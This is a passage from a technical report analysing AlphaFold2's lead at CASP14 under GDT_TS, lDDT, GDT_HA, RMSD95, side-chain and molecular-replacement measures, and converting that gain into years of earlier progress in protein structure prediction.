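| AlphaFold2, 2020 | 84.6 |
| Best of the rest, 2020 | 66.5 |
| Best servers, 2020 | 61 |
| Best models, 2018 | about 62 |

AlphaFold2 therefore scored 18.1 points higher than the best of the rest and about 22.6 points higher than the best models of 2018. The best of the rest scored about 4.5 points higher than the best models of two years earlier, though on different proteins.

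No group achieved the composite's average of 66.5, which is based on the best of more than a hundred entries for each unit, chosen in hindsight. BAKER's own average over these units therefore can't have been higher than 66.5, so AlphaFold2 led it by at least 18 points. BAKER found roughly the right fold for 74% of the units and BAKER-experimental for almost 80%, close to the 81% for all groups except AlphaFold2 combined. The Baker laboratory's models thus usually had the right overall shape but were much less precise than AlphaFold2's.

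Comparing first models also rewards groups for recognising which of their models is best. Some of the best models from tFold-IDT_human, one of Tencent's entries, came much closer to the top than its first-ranked models. Comparing best models might therefore show a somewhat smaller lead for AlphaFold2, which had little to gain from better ranking.

The best models' average of 62 for 2018 appears to conflict with Pereira and colleagues' report that the 2018 AlphaFold averaged a GDT_TS of 70 on very difficult targets. AlphaFold's models were among those from which the best were chosen, so its average can't exceed the best models' average unless the two cover different targets or were calculated differently.

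The lower figure has more support. In the organisers' chart of progress, Kryshtafovych and colleagues put the 2018 trend line at just above 60 for the hardest targets. *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies* reports that the top human group of 2018 (DeepMind's) averaged a TM-score of 0.587 on 31 free-modelling targets. TM-score is a similar measure that runs from 0 to 1. The 70 may refer to a smaller set of targets or may be imprecise.

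The choice between them affects the conclusion. If the 2018 AlphaFold had averaged 70 on comparable targets, the second-best group in 2020 would still have been behind it. That would be hard to reconcile with Pereira and colleagues' finding that the second-best method of 2020 beat the best of 2018, unless the 2020 targets were considerably harder.

### Gaps on single targets

The average lead of 18 points conceals large differences between targets:

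| Unit | AlphaFold2 | Best rival | Lead (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1064 (ORF8) | 87.0 | 42.9 | 44 |
| T1049 | 93.1 | 71.3 | 22 |
| T1033 | 87.7 | 75.5 | 12 |
| T1094-D2 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 1 |
| T1029 | about 45 | 45.8 | −1 |

On the coronavirus protein ORF8, the score of AlphaFold2's first model was twice that of the best first model from any other group, which misplaced a strand at the start of the chain. ORF8 was one of the proteins on which DeepMind's researchers intervened by hand, and their choice of first model helped. That model scored 11.8 points more than the average of AlphaFold2's five submissions, but even the average, about 75, was far above the score of any other group's first model.

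The runner-up on ORF8, a group called xianmingpan, came 103rd in CASP's GDT_TS ranking with a floor of 0 and had an average z-score of −1.23. When nearly every group gets a target wrong, the runner-up may have come second mostly by luck.

The gap was only 1.2 points on T1094-D2, part of a viral enzyme. Zhang-Server's model scored 78.3, and FEIG-R2 refined it to 89.0. FEIG-R2 improved 21 of the 23 Zhang-Server models that started above 50, by five points on average. Such refinement could bring a good model close to AlphaFold2's, but only if the fold was already right.

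For about 40% of the difficult units, at least one other group's first model came within 15% of AlphaFold2's score. This threshold is generous, since a model scoring 73 would meet it if AlphaFold2 scored 85. The 12-point gap on T1033 also falls within it. The average lead over all 38 units was 18.1 points, so the lead on the other 60% must have averaged at least 20.

Kinch and colleagues also sorted the units by how about 50 leading groups scored on them. The units for which all these groups found the right fold were in the borderline FM/TBM class. Every method except AlphaFold2 struggled with a set of mostly FM units at the other end, although the Baker entries found the right fold for some of them.

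The assessments disagree on how often another group beat AlphaFold2. Kinch and colleagues count two cases among the 38 difficult units, T1029 and T1047s2-D3 (a domain from the bacterial flagellum). Kryshtafovych and colleagues count four among all targets. Pereira and colleagues write that AlphaFold2 had the best model for 89 of 97 targets, which leaves eight where it did not.

The counts differ partly because the count of two covers only difficult units and first models, while the count of four also includes the easier targets and comes from the organisers' analysis of best models. The count of eight may include the four server-only units, which were not open to AlphaFold2; together with the organisers' four, these would make eight. Neither paper confirms this, however, and 97 is one more than the official number of units. Pereira and colleagues may also have judged the best model by a different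 score.

At least one of these defeats means little, because the comparison used the inaccurate NMR structure. On that target, T1029, a server from Daisuke Kihara's laboratory scored 45.8 and AlphaFold2 came third.

### The field without AlphaFold2

AlphaFold2 was not a server, so other entrants could not build on its models during the round. Removing it from the results therefore gives a fair picture of what CASP14 would have looked like without it.

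CASP14 would still have been a good round without AlphaFold2. The organisers' trend line for all other groups is clearly above the line for 2018, and the CASP14 servers alone did about as well as the best models from all groups in 2018. The average for difficult targets rose by only 4.5 points, but this probably understates the improvement if, as AlQuraishi judged, the targets were harder than in earlier rounds.

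The Baker laboratory entered its Robetta server in CASP14 unchanged from 2018, which allows a comparison of its old and new servers on the same targets. The old server's average GDT_TS z-score was −0.47, and the new one, Baker-RosettaServer, averaged 0.50. Two years of work had moved the laboratory's server up by about one standard deviation, from below the field's average to above it. Robetta was not the best method of 2018, though, and the 2018 AlphaFold did not take part in CASP14, so nobody could compare that version directly with the new methods.

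The Baker laboratory's trRosetta method offers an indirect comparison. It predicts the distances between residues and their relative orientations, then builds a model that fits them. On the 31 free-modelling targets from 2018 mentioned above, it had an average TM-score of 0.625, against 0.587 for the top human group. This was a retrospective test on proteins whose structures were already public, so it is weaker evidence than a CASP result. *Protein tertiary structure prediction and refinement using deep learning and Rosetta* (Anishchenko, Baek and colleagues, 2021) describes how the laboratory extended trRosetta for CASP14 to use templates and the output of a language model trained on protein sequences.

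Pereira and colleagues conclude that the Baker methods were on average more accurate than the best models of 2018, but not in their side chains. A biologist in 2020 would also have struggled to match the best models from groups other than AlphaFold2, because that requires knowing which model to pick for each protein. CASP tests programs that estimate the accuracy of models without seeing the true structure. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the most effective of these programs chose models that scored, on average, about 10 GDT_TS points lower than the best one available.

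The other groups' results in 2020, however, probably owed something to DeepMind's earlier work. Kinch and colleagues observe that other groups seemed to catch up with the 2018 AlphaFold after DeepMind published its method, and Pereira and colleagues also credit that system with opening the path that several groups followed. Without it, the best results from other groups might well have averaged less than 66.5 in 2020.

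It is hard to say how much less, because the 2018 AlphaFold was itself built directly on ideas and methods that the CASP community had pioneered, as Kryshtafovych and colleagues stress. Several other leading groups in 2018 were already using deep learning to predict contacts or distances between residues, so they would probably have made some of the same progress anyway.

There is less evidence that another group was about to produce something like AlphaFold2. Most rivals predicted contacts or distances and built a model from them in a separate step, whereas AlphaFold2's network produced the coordinates directly. It also used attention, a technique that lets a network learn which parts of its input to combine. A few other groups, including tFold, also used attention, but their networks still predicted contacts or distances. These groups also didn't use metagenomic sequences, which come from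 DNA collected in the environment and can include more relatives of a protein.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the other entrants together probably had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, but that these were divided among many competing groups. A shortage of resources in the field as a whole therefore doesn't explain the gap.

The gap closed quickly afterwards. By October 2021, when the organisers published their overview, the Baker laboratory had reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold2's. In the 2022 round no single group stood out, and *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* notes that most of the best-scoring groups used AlphaFold2 in some way. But DeepMind had outlined its method at the CASP14 conference and later published it in full with the code, so this doesn't show how long other groups would have needed to catch up on their own.

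## How the gain changes under lDDT and other accuracy scores

AlphaFold2's 18-point lead on the difficult targets is in GDT_TS, which uses only the Cα atoms and gives some credit for atoms up to 8 Å out of place. The other atoms make up almost 90% of a protein model, according to *lDDT Local Distance Difference Test*, SWISS-MODEL's documentation of a scoring program. CASP also calculates scores that include these atoms, apply stricter cutoffs or avoid superposition. AlphaFold2 stays first in the assessors' comparisons, but its lead varies a lot.

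### How lDDT works

The local Distance Difference Test (lDDT) compares distances within the model with the same distances within the experimental structure, so it needs no superposition. CASP assessors introduced it in 2010. Mariani, Biasini and colleagues (2013), in *lDDT*, describe the standard calculation:

1. List all pairs of atoms that belong to different residues and are less than 15 Å apart in the experimental structure.
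2. Measure the distance between the same two atoms in the model.
3. Find the percentage of these distances that match the experimental ones to within 0.5 Å, then do the same for 1, 2 and 4 Å.
4. Average the four percentages.

Suppose two atoms are 10 Å apart in the experimental structure and 11.3 Å apart in the model. The 1.3 Å difference is within the 2 and 4 Å tolerances but not the 0.5 and 1 Å tolerances, so this pair gets half credit. A model that preserves 60%, 80%, 95% and 99% of the distances at the four tolerances scores 83.5. If an atom is missing from the model, all its distances count as not preserved.

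The score can also penalise physically impossible models. If atoms in a side chain overlap badly or have very unusual bond lengths or angles, every distance involving that side chain counts as not preserved. If the problem is in the backbone, this applies to every distance involving the residue.

A model with the wrong fold still has an lDDT above zero. Mariani and colleagues made 200 deliberately wrong models by building each protein's side chains on the backbone of a protein with a different fold. The models' median lDDT was 20 on a scale of 0 to 100, about the same as the GDT_TS of a random model.

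lDDT and GDT_TS differ most when a protein has a hinge. Suppose a protein has two domains of 100 residues each, and a model gets both domains exactly right but the angle between them badly wrong. Its GDT_TS is only slightly above 50, because a superposition can fit only one domain at a time. But all the distances within each domain are correct, so if 5% of the listed pairs have one atom in each domain, the model's lDDT is at least 95 even if all of those distances are wrong.

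AlphaFold2's model of T1091, a CASP14 target with four domains joined by flexible loops, shows how far a superposition score can fall in this way. Pereira and colleagues report that the model's GDT_HA, a stricter version of GDT_TS, was 52.3 for the whole chain but between 80.7 and 90.2 for the separate domains.

Mariani and colleagues chose the 15 Å limit by testing many values on models of multidomain proteins from 2010. A very short limit made the score insensitive to the overall fold, while a very long one gave more weight to the positions of the domains. Because lDDT tolerates hinge errors, programs can score whole chains without anyone first dividing them into domains. Studer and colleagues say this is why CAMEO, an automated benchmark for structure prediction, uses lDDT as its main score.

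This advantage matters less in CASP14's main results because the assessors had already split most flexible proteins into separate units. Any remaining difference between lDDT and GDT_TS on these units arises mainly because lDDT includes more atoms, uses stricter tolerances and measures distances only between nearby atoms.

### AlphaFold2's lead under lDDT

Kinch and colleagues found that, on the 38 difficult units, the top seven entries by lDDT were the same as in the official ranking, with AlphaFold2 first. Pereira and colleagues used lDDT as one of the nine parts of their combined score. Neither paper gives an average lDDT for each group or for the best models of 2018, so the papers show that AlphaFold2 led on lDDT but not by how many points.

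AlphaFold2's lead could be larger or smaller under lDDT than under GDT_TS. A slight bend in a long helix can move its far end by several ångströms, which lowers GDT_TS, but it barely changes the distances between neighbouring atoms, which lDDT scores. lDDT therefore penalises models less for a distorted overall shape if their local structure is good, which probably helps AlphaFold2's rivals. But lDDT also counts side chains and includes a 0.5 Å tolerance, both of which favour AlphaFold2.

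Kinch and colleagues also tried the formula that CASP13's assessors had used for template-based models, which combines lDDT with GDT_HA and three other scores. The gaps between the top groups were wider under this formula, and they concluded that AlphaFold2 stood out more under scores that reward high accuracy. This result doesn't isolate the effect of lDDT, since the formula gives GDT_HA three times as much weight as lDDT.

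Many lDDT figures quoted for AlphaFold2 are actually pLDDT, the confidence value it gives each residue. pLDDT is AlphaFold2's own prediction of the lDDT that the residue would get against an experimental structure. Because it is a prediction rather than a measurement, a high pLDDT can't serve as evidence of AlphaFold2's accuracy in CASP14.

AlphaFold2's predicted lDDT score (pLDDT) is quite accurate on average. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) compares predicted and measured scores for 10,795 protein chains released after the system's training data. The correlation was 0.76, and the line of best fit puts the measured score at about 88.6 for a chain with a pLDDT of 90. Individual chains can be well above or below this line.

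pLDDT also predicts a version of lDDT that uses only Cα atoms. *AlphaFold model quality self‐assessment improvement via deep graph learning* describes the all-atom version as a different and more stringent score. Comparing AlphaFold2's pLDDT with a rival's measured all-atom lDDT would therefore exaggerate AlphaFold2's lead even if its confidence were perfectly calibrated.

### GDT_HA and the effect of stricter cutoffs

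GDT_HA halves each of the four GDT_TS cutoffs:

GDT_HA = (P0.5 + P1 + P2 + P4) / 4

Suppose the good model from the GDT_TS example also places 30% of its Cα atoms within 0.5 Å, and the weaker one 5%. The table adds an invented poor model, which gets most of the fold wrong.

| Model | P0.5 | P1 | P2 | P4 | P8 | GDT_TS | GDT_HA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30 | 60 | 85 | 95 | 100 | 85 | 67.5 |
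| Weaker | 5 | 20 | 45 | 75 | 95 | 58.75 | 36.25 |
| Poor | 1 | 5 | 15 | 35 | 60 | 28.75 | 14 |

The good model leads the weaker one by 26.25 points in GDT_TS and 31.25 in GDT_HA. The two scores share three of their four cutoffs, so the change comes entirely from replacing P8 with P0.5. The lead is 5 points on P8 and 25 on P0.5, and each cutoff makes up a quarter of the score, so the replacement adds 5 points to the lead.

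A stricter score can shrink a gain. The step from the poor model to the weaker one falls from 30 points in GDT_TS to 22.25 in GDT_HA, because its biggest improvements are at 4 and 8 Å. It is the larger of the two steps in GDT_TS but the smaller in GDT_HA.

Kinch and colleagues recall that 2018 was the first year in which every difficult target had at least one model that roughly captured its fold, though few models were accurate in detail. AlphaFold2's main contribution in 2020 was accurate detail. Because GDT_HA gives more weight to detail, it tends to make the 2020 advance look larger and earlier advances on hard targets look smaller.

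Pereira and colleagues give AlphaFold2 a median GDT_HA of 78 over all units and around 80 in every difficulty class. On free-modelling targets, the hardest class, BAKER and BAKER-experimental had medians just above 40, and the Baker laboratory's automatic server had about 30. Taken at face value, these medians put AlphaFold2 nearly 40 points ahead of its closest rivals on those targets.

However, the figure of 80 is probably too high for the free-modelling class. The gap between a model's GDT_TS and GDT_HA is a quarter of the difference between P8 and P0.5. AlphaFold2's median GDT_TS for free modelling was 87.0, so a GDT_HA of 80 would put P0.5 only 28 points below P8, at about 70%. The medians over all units, 92.4 for GDT_TS and 78 for GDT_HA, suggest a P0.5 of only about 40%. AlphaFold2 is unlikely to have placed far more atoms within half an ångström on the hardest proteins than on proteins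 in general.

A free-modelling median in the low 70s would fit the other figures better, though this is only a rough check because medians don't combine exactly. AlphaFold2's lead over the best Baker method would then be about 30 points, still much larger than the 18-point lead in GDT_TS. However, the GDT_TS figure is a mean that also covers the FM/TBM units and compares AlphaFold2 with the best of the rest.

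### Errors in ångströms

DeepMind's own paper on the system gives the lead as a distance. Jumper and colleagues measured the error of each group's models on 87 CASP14 domains and took the median:

| Atoms | AlphaFold2 | Next best method |
|---|---|---|
| Cα only | 0.96 Å (0.85–1.16) | 2.8 Å (2.7–4.0) |
| All atoms | 1.5 Å (1.2–1.6) | 3.5 Å (3.1–4.2) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. On the backbone, the runner-up's median error was 2.9 times as large as AlphaFold2's, though the ends of the intervals give ratios from 2.3 to 4.7. With side chains included, the ratio falls to 2.3, even though the gap grows slightly, from 1.8 to 2.0 ångströms. The ratio falls because the extra atoms add about half an ångström or more to both errors, which is a larger proportional increase for AlphaFold2's smaller error.

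These figures use RMSD95, a variant of RMSD that ignores the worst-fitting 5% of Cα atoms. The program superimposes the model on the experimental structure, superimposes it again using only the 95% of Cα atoms that fit best, and repeats the process for five rounds.

RMSD95 is meant to stop a few atoms from dominating the result. The good model with a loose tail in the earlier example has an RMSD of about 4.6 Å but an RMSD95 of 1 Å. Jumper and colleagues explain that RMSD95 is less affected by apparent errors caused by the crystal, but they acknowledge that the discarded 5% sometimes contains real mistakes.

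This probably explains why DeepMind's announcement in November 2020 gave an error of about 1.6 Å, while the later paper gives 0.96 Å. The announcement used the ordinary RMSD, which counts the worst residues fully. If 95% of a model's atoms have an RMSD of 0.96 Å, a typical error of only 5.8 Å in the remaining 5% raises the total to 1.6 Å. In a domain of 150 residues, that 5% would be seven or eight residues, such as a loose end of the chain.

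The 0.96 Å figure therefore doesn't mean that AlphaFold2 improved after the announcement. The paper's 1.5 Å is also a different measurement from the announcement's 1.6 Å, because it includes side chains and leaves out the worst 5%.

Jumper and colleagues tested AlphaFold2 on 3,144 recently published chains without a close template in its training data and found a median RMSD95 of 1.46 Å. The CASP14 figure is lower at least partly because CASP scores domains separately, which gives smaller errors than scoring whole chains.

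### Side chains

Side chains determine much of what a protein binds to, so a model with an accurate backbone can still be of limited use. Kinch and colleagues compared side chains on seven difficult units with high-resolution X-ray structures. They used GDC_SC, a GDT-like score for side-chain placement, and CAD-ss, which compares the contact areas between side chains without superposition. For each unit, they compared AlphaFold2 with the group with the next-best GDC_SC.

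| Mean over seven units | AlphaFold2 | Next best | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDT_TS | 92.8 | 68.6 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| CAD-ss, multiplied by 100 | 68 | 40 | 28 | 1.7 |
| GDC_SC | 62.6 | 29.8 | 32.8 | 2.1 |

All three rows of this table use the same models of the same proteins, so it shows the effect of the score more clearly than most comparisons. The gap is about nine points larger in GDC_SC than in GDT_TS. Choosing the rivals by GDT_TS instead would make the GDT_TS gap even smaller. On the coronavirus protein ORF8, for example, the rival in this table scored 33.2 in GDT_TS, and another group scored 42.9.

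A side chain can't be in the right place if its backbone is wrong, so a side-chain score partly measures the backbone again. Kinch and colleagues therefore leave open how much of AlphaFold2's larger lead comes from the side chains themselves. T1065s2, one of the seven units, helps separate the two because BAKER's backbone there was almost as good as AlphaFold2's, with a GDT_TS of 96.2 against 98.5. BAKER's side chains still scored lower, at 60.0 against 71.5.

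However, on T1046s1, another of the seven units, AlphaFold2 had a GDT_TS of 97.2 but a GDC_SC of only 60.6, about the same as BAKER's model of T1065s2. The comparison is loose because the proteins are different, but it suggests that much of AlphaFold2's usual advantage in side chains comes from its better backbones.

Pereira and colleagues used a score that depends less directly on backbone position. It compares the twist angles of the bonds in each side chain and runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1. Most of the ten best methods scored around 0.4 in every difficulty class. AlphaFold2 was significantly better in every class, and its side chains were more accurate on hard targets than the other methods' were on easy ones.

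On this side-chain score, only AlphaFold2 improved on the best models of 2016 and 2018. The best models from all other groups in 2020 were no more accurate than those earlier ones. AlphaFold2's side-chain gain is therefore about the same whether it is measured against the other 2020 groups or the best models of 2018, unlike its gain in GDT_TS.

### A practical test: solving crystal structures

Crystallographers can test whether a predicted model is accurate enough to help solve a crystal structure. An X-ray experiment records how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays in each direction but not the phases of the scattered waves, which researchers also need to locate the atoms. In molecular replacement, a program places a predicted model or a similar known structure in the crystal and uses it to estimate the phases. According to the review *AlphaFold two years on*, this typically works if the model's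 RMSD is below 1.5 Å, and it may work if half the atoms are within 2 Å of their true positions.

Pereira and colleagues tried AlphaFold2's models on 32 sets of crystal data from CASP14 and solved 30. The full model worked for 26 of these. The other four worked only after the program AMPLE had removed the parts that AlphaFold2 marked as least reliable. In three of those four, AlphaFold2 had predicted part of the protein accurately but not its overall shape.

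Neither of the two failures was clearly a failure of prediction. T1091 is the protein with four flexibly joined domains, and the largest provided a solution when the assessors tried them one by one. For T1032, AlphaFold2's model was fairly accurate, with a GDT_HA of 75.6, but the data had low resolution and the crystal's repeating unit contained six copies of the protein. Counting T1091, AlphaFold2's models solved 31 of the 32.

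The result shows that AlphaFold2's models were useful, but not how much more useful than other groups' models. Pereira and colleagues ran this test only on AlphaFold2's models because the test takes a lot of computing time. In their conference slides, Lupas and colleagues describe trying the 20 best models from other groups on three targets, but three targets are too few for a baseline.

The runner-up's median backbone error gives a partial baseline. It was 2.8 Å even with the worst 5% of atoms left out, well above the usual limit of 1.5 Å. A typical model from that group would therefore probably have failed without trimming, while a typical AlphaFold2 model was accurate enough.

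Millán, Keegan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the utility of CASP14 models for molecular replacement*, made a more direct comparison using CASP's refinement category, where groups try to improve an existing model. They tested 16 starting models for 13 targets. All three from AlphaFold2 worked for molecular replacement, compared with two of the 13 from other groups. Other groups' starting models for the same three targets all failed.

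However, in nine of the 13 cases, the starting model had failed but at least one group refined it enough to work, though a few of these cases repeat the same target with more time. The original success rate of two in 13 therefore understates what other groups could have achieved by combining their methods. The sample is also small, and the organisers had selected the models for a different purpose.

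Millán and colleagues also developed a score that estimates, without crystal data, how useful a model would be for molecular replacement, so they could apply it to all 96 units. A score of 1 means the model is as good as a structure of the same protein from a different crystal. A score of about 0.1 corresponds to a template that shares 30% of its sequence with the target, which crystallographers usually consider enough for molecular replacement. Most of AlphaFold2's models reached 0.1, but so did a substantial fraction of the best models from other groups.

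AlphaFold2's real advantage in solving structures was therefore probably large, but far less than 30 to zero. The comparison with earlier rounds is more one-sided. Before 2020, assessors tested only template-based models this way, because almost no model of a harder target was close enough to the real structure to make the test worthwhile.

*AlphaFold two years on* describes a later test on 215 structures that crystallographers had solved by measuring the phases experimentally, which suggests that molecular replacement had failed with the models then available. With AlphaFold models, molecular replacement succeeded in 208 cases. The test wasn't blind like CASP, but it covered many more proteins, and its selection of difficult cases partly makes up for the lack of a baseline from earlier models.

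### Why the scores disagree

AlphaFold2's lead is largest under scores with a level of accuracy that it usually reached but its rivals usually missed. Its median backbone error was about 1 Å, compared with about 2.8 Å for its rivals, so cutoffs of 1 and 2 Å separate them well. An 8 Å cutoff hardly separates them because both usually meet it, and a 0.1 Å cutoff would hardly do so either, because both would usually miss it. The lead is larger under GDT_HA, side-chain scores and molecular replacement because these are stricter than GDT_TS but AlphaFold2 could still meet them.

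AlphaFold2's lead is smaller under scores for the overall fold. It found the right fold for almost all the difficult units, but the other groups together found it for 81%, so the gap is less than 20 percentage points. Kinch and colleagues describe GDT_TS as a middle ground between scores for the fold and scores that require accurate models.

AlphaFold2's lead can also be smaller on measures of physical plausibility. Pereira and colleagues developed DipDiff, which compares how realistic the backbone geometry is in the model and in the experimental structure. AlphaFold2's models scored slightly better than the experimental structures on average, but a model can have a perfectly realistic backbone and still have the wrong fold. The best models from other groups had improved little in backbone geometry since 2018.

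Changing the score affects the order of the groups below AlphaFold2 more than AlphaFold2's own position. BAKER ranks above BAKER-experimental on scores for high accuracy but below it on scores for the overall fold. An all-atom version of CAD moves two of Tencent's tFold entries into fifth and sixth place, ahead of the Zhang laboratory's two leading servers, although the tFold averages are only marginally better.

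Strict scores also inflate z-scores, which makes the lead look larger than it is. Most models score close to zero, so the standard deviation is small. If 145 groups submitted equally bad models and one group submitted a better one, the better model's z-score would be about 12, whether it was ahead by one point or fifty. On the difficult units, AlphaFold2's GDC_SC z-scores added up to 186.4, an average of 4.9, and its average z-score for usefulness in molecular replacement was 8.28.

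## Converting the gain into years of earlier progress

How surprising AlphaFold2's accuracy was depends on how quickly scores had been rising before 2020. One way to account for this is to convert the gain into years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts, a research group that looks for historical precedents for abrupt progress in AI, did this for other technologies in its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which measures a jump by how many years ahead of the extrapolated earlier trend it came.

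For CASP, the conversion takes four steps:

1. Choose a series of past scores.
2. Fit a line to the series to find the yearly gain.
3. Extend the line to 2020.
4. Subtract the line's value in 2020 from AlphaFold2's score and divide the difference by the yearly gain.

Suppose a series stands at 40 in 2016 and rises by 2 points a year, so it should reach 48 in 2020. A system that scores 88 that year is 40 points above the trend, which equals 20 years of progress at the earlier rate.

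The number of years depends heavily on the yearly gain. The same 40-point excess equals 40 years of progress at 1 point a year, 80 years at 0.5 and 400 years at 0.1. If the trend is flat, the yearly gain is zero and the number of years is undefined. A huge number may therefore reflect slow earlier progress more than the quality of the new method.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on AI Impacts' study of 37 technological trends, but it appeared in April 2020, months before the CASP14 results. AlQuraishi published a conversion of the gain from the 2018 round into years of progress. The conversions of the 2020 result below are this report's own calculations from published scores.

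### AlQuraishi's conversion for 2018

In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), AlQuraishi compared the 2018 AlphaFold's gain in mean GDT_TS on free-modelling targets with the average gain per round between 2012 and 2016. He estimated the advance at about 1.8 rounds of usual progress. Rounds are two years apart, so this was about 3.6 years of progress in two years, and the field's best score came about 1.6 years early. The runner-up, from Yang Zhang's laboratory, improved by almost exactly the expected amount.

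AlQuraishi warned against putting much trust in this baseline, because it covers only a few recent rounds. The curve had been basically flat for roughly ten years before 2012, so including those years would have lowered the usual gain per round and raised his figure of 1.8.

A shorter baseline would have lowered AlQuraishi's figure of 1.8 rounds. He also writes that the gain from 2014 to 2016 was about as large as the 2018 gain, so measured against that round alone, the 2018 AlphaFold made about one round of usual progress. Both statements hold if the gain from 2012 to 2014 was only about 0.1 times the 2018 gain. The two earlier gains then average 0.55 times the 2018 gain, and 1 / 0.55 is about 1.8. Nearly all of the gain in his baseline would therefore come from 2014 to 2016.

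He also extrapolated the trend with the 2018 AlphaFold included, which put the mean at about 85 in 2022, though he saw no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new ideas. AlphaFold2 averaged 84.6 on the difficult targets in 2020, about two years ahead of even this faster trend. The comparison is approximate because the 84.6 average also includes borderline FM/TBM targets.

AlQuraishi's expectations for accurate detail were much lower. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* he recalls that in 2018 he did not expect most targets to score above 90 until the late 2020s. By that standard AlphaFold2 was roughly seven to nine years early. This is weaker evidence than the forecast of 85, because he did not write down this expectation at the time. He also compared the result to having 2020's image-recognition accuracy in 2012, eight years early, but he meant this only as an analogy.

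### The historical series for free-modelling targets

Our World in Data's *Top accuracy of protein structure predictions at CASP competitions* (2022) gives the best team's median GDT_TS on free-modelling targets for each of the eight rounds from 2006 to 2020. Our World in Data used WebPlotDigitizer to read the values off a chart in Stanford University's yearly AI report (AI Index, 2021), which had adapted the chart from DeepMind's announcement. The data therefore come from one of the entrants, and reading them off an image adds a small error.

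AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) puts the best score at about 40 in 2016 and just under 60 in 2018, before AlphaFold2's 87.0 in 2020. Lupas and colleagues describe the free-modelling predictions at the first CASP, in 1994, as essentially random, which corresponds to a score of about 20.

The table joins the first and last score of each period with a straight line and extends it to 2020. It rounds the 2018 median up to 60.

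| Baseline | Points a year | Expected in 2020 | AlphaFold2's excess | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2016 | 0.91 | 43.6 | 43.4 | 48 |
| 1994–2018 | 1.67 | 63.3 | 23.7 | 14 |
| 2016–2018 | 10 | 80 | 7 | 0.7 |
| No change, at the 2016 level | 0 | 40 | 47 | undefined |

Every row uses the same AlphaFold2 score, but the estimates range from less than a year to more than 48 years. Adding the 2018 round to the long baseline cuts the estimate from 48 years to 14, because it nearly doubles the yearly gain and raises the level from which the trend continues.

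The baseline trend can stop in 2016 or include 2018. Stopping in 2016 compares AlphaFold2 with progress before DeepMind took part. If the jumps of 2018 and 2020 both came from the switch to deep learning, it also keeps part of that advance out of the baseline. The argument for including 2018 is that new methods were already producing gains at CASP before DeepMind took part. According to *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)—Round XII*, the accuracy of predicted contacts doubled in 2016, and models without a template improved dramatically as a result.

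Anyone making a forecast in 2019 would have known the 2018 result, so leaving it out makes the 2020 result look more surprising than it was. The trend from 1994 to 2018 includes that result without assuming that the pace of improvement from 2016 to 2018 would continue. The 2016 to 2018 baseline does assume this, although it measures the pace from only two rounds. If the 2018 median was 58 instead of 60, the estimate from that baseline rises from 0.7 years to 1.2. CASP takes place only every two years, so differences of less than two years mean little.

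AlphaFold2's gain had a recent precedent. The best median score rose by about 20 points from 2016 to 2018 and by about 27 points, or 1.35 times as much, from 2018 to 2020.

### How uncertain the yearly gain is

Each median comes from a small set of proteins. If we assume that a team's scores on the 23 free-modelling units of 2020 have a standard deviation of 15 points, their median has a standard error of about 4 points. A team could gain or lose four points from one round to the next just because the proteins were different. The true error is probably larger, because units cut from the same protein are not independent.

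A standard error of 4 points in each median makes a slow trend hard to detect. The six rounds from 2006 to 2016 lie 5, 3, 1, 1, 3 and 5 years from the midpoint, 2011, and the squares of these distances add up to 70. For a line fitted through those rounds, the standard error of the yearly gain is the error of one median divided by the square root of that sum, so it is 4 / √70, or 0.48 points a year. The 95% interval extends about 0.94 points a year to either side of the estimate. The best median would therefore have to rise by more than nine points in ten years for the trend to be distinguishable from a flat line.

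To see how this affects the conversion, suppose the best median stayed at 30 from 2006 to 2014, then rose to 40 in 2016 and 60 in 2018. The table is based on a least-squares line fitted to all the rounds in each period, with the uncertainty estimated from the scatter around the line.

| Period | Points a year | 95% interval | Years of earlier progress | Years at the steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
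| 2006–2016 | 0.71 | −0.43 to 1.86 | 68 | 21 |
| 2006–2018 | 1.96 | −0.04 to 3.97 | 18 | 5 |

Both intervals for the yearly gain include zero, and the number of years grows without limit as that gain approaches zero. The data therefore give a lower bound on the number of years but no upper bound, though the best estimates of 68 and 18 years still have some meaning.

The line to 2018 also fits its last point badly, passing through 47.5 when the invented median for that year is 60. About a third of AlphaFold2's excess over the line therefore already existed in 2018. Starting from 60 in 2018 and adding 1.96 points a year gives 12 years instead of 18.

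The slope of the 2016 to 2018 baseline is also uncertain. With a standard error of 4 points for each median, the 95% interval for the 20-point gain is about 9 to 31 points. If the gain was 9 points, AlphaFold2 was about four years early, but if it was 31, the trend would have reached 91 in 2020, slightly above AlphaFold2's score.

Sampling error matters much less for the size of the gain itself. On the same assumptions, the 27-point gain from 2018 to 2020 has an interval of about 16 to 38 points, which is far from zero.

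### A second conversion on difficult targets

AlphaFold2's lead can also be compared with the progress other groups made between 2018 and 2020. Kinch and colleagues report that, excluding AlphaFold2, the best models' mean score on the difficult targets rose from 62 to 66.5 over those two years, or 2.25 points a year. At that rate, closing the 18.1-point gap between 66.5 and AlphaFold2's mean of 84.6 would take about 8 years.

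Unlike the ones above, this conversion estimates how long the other groups would have needed to reach AlphaFold2's accuracy at their 2018 to 2020 pace. The starting figure of 62 includes models from DeepMind's 2018 AlphaFold, so the other groups had to overtake that system before they showed any gain.

The 8-year estimate depends on a difference of only 4.5 points between two sets of proteins. If the scores have a standard deviation of 15 and each round has 38 difficult units, the 95% interval for this difference runs from about −2 to 11 points. At the high end, the other groups gained 5.6 points a year and AlphaFold2's lead equals about 3 years. The interval includes zero, so again the number of years has no upper bound.

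Harder targets in 2020 would also make the 8-year estimate too high, because they would hide part of the other groups' progress. Suppose the 2020 targets were hard enough to lower the other groups' average by five points. Their real gain would then be 9.5 points, or 4.75 points a year, and the same lead would equal 3.8 years. AlQuraishi's remark about the harder CASP14 targets makes an overestimate likely, though he doesn't give its size.

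### Why a bounded score needs a check

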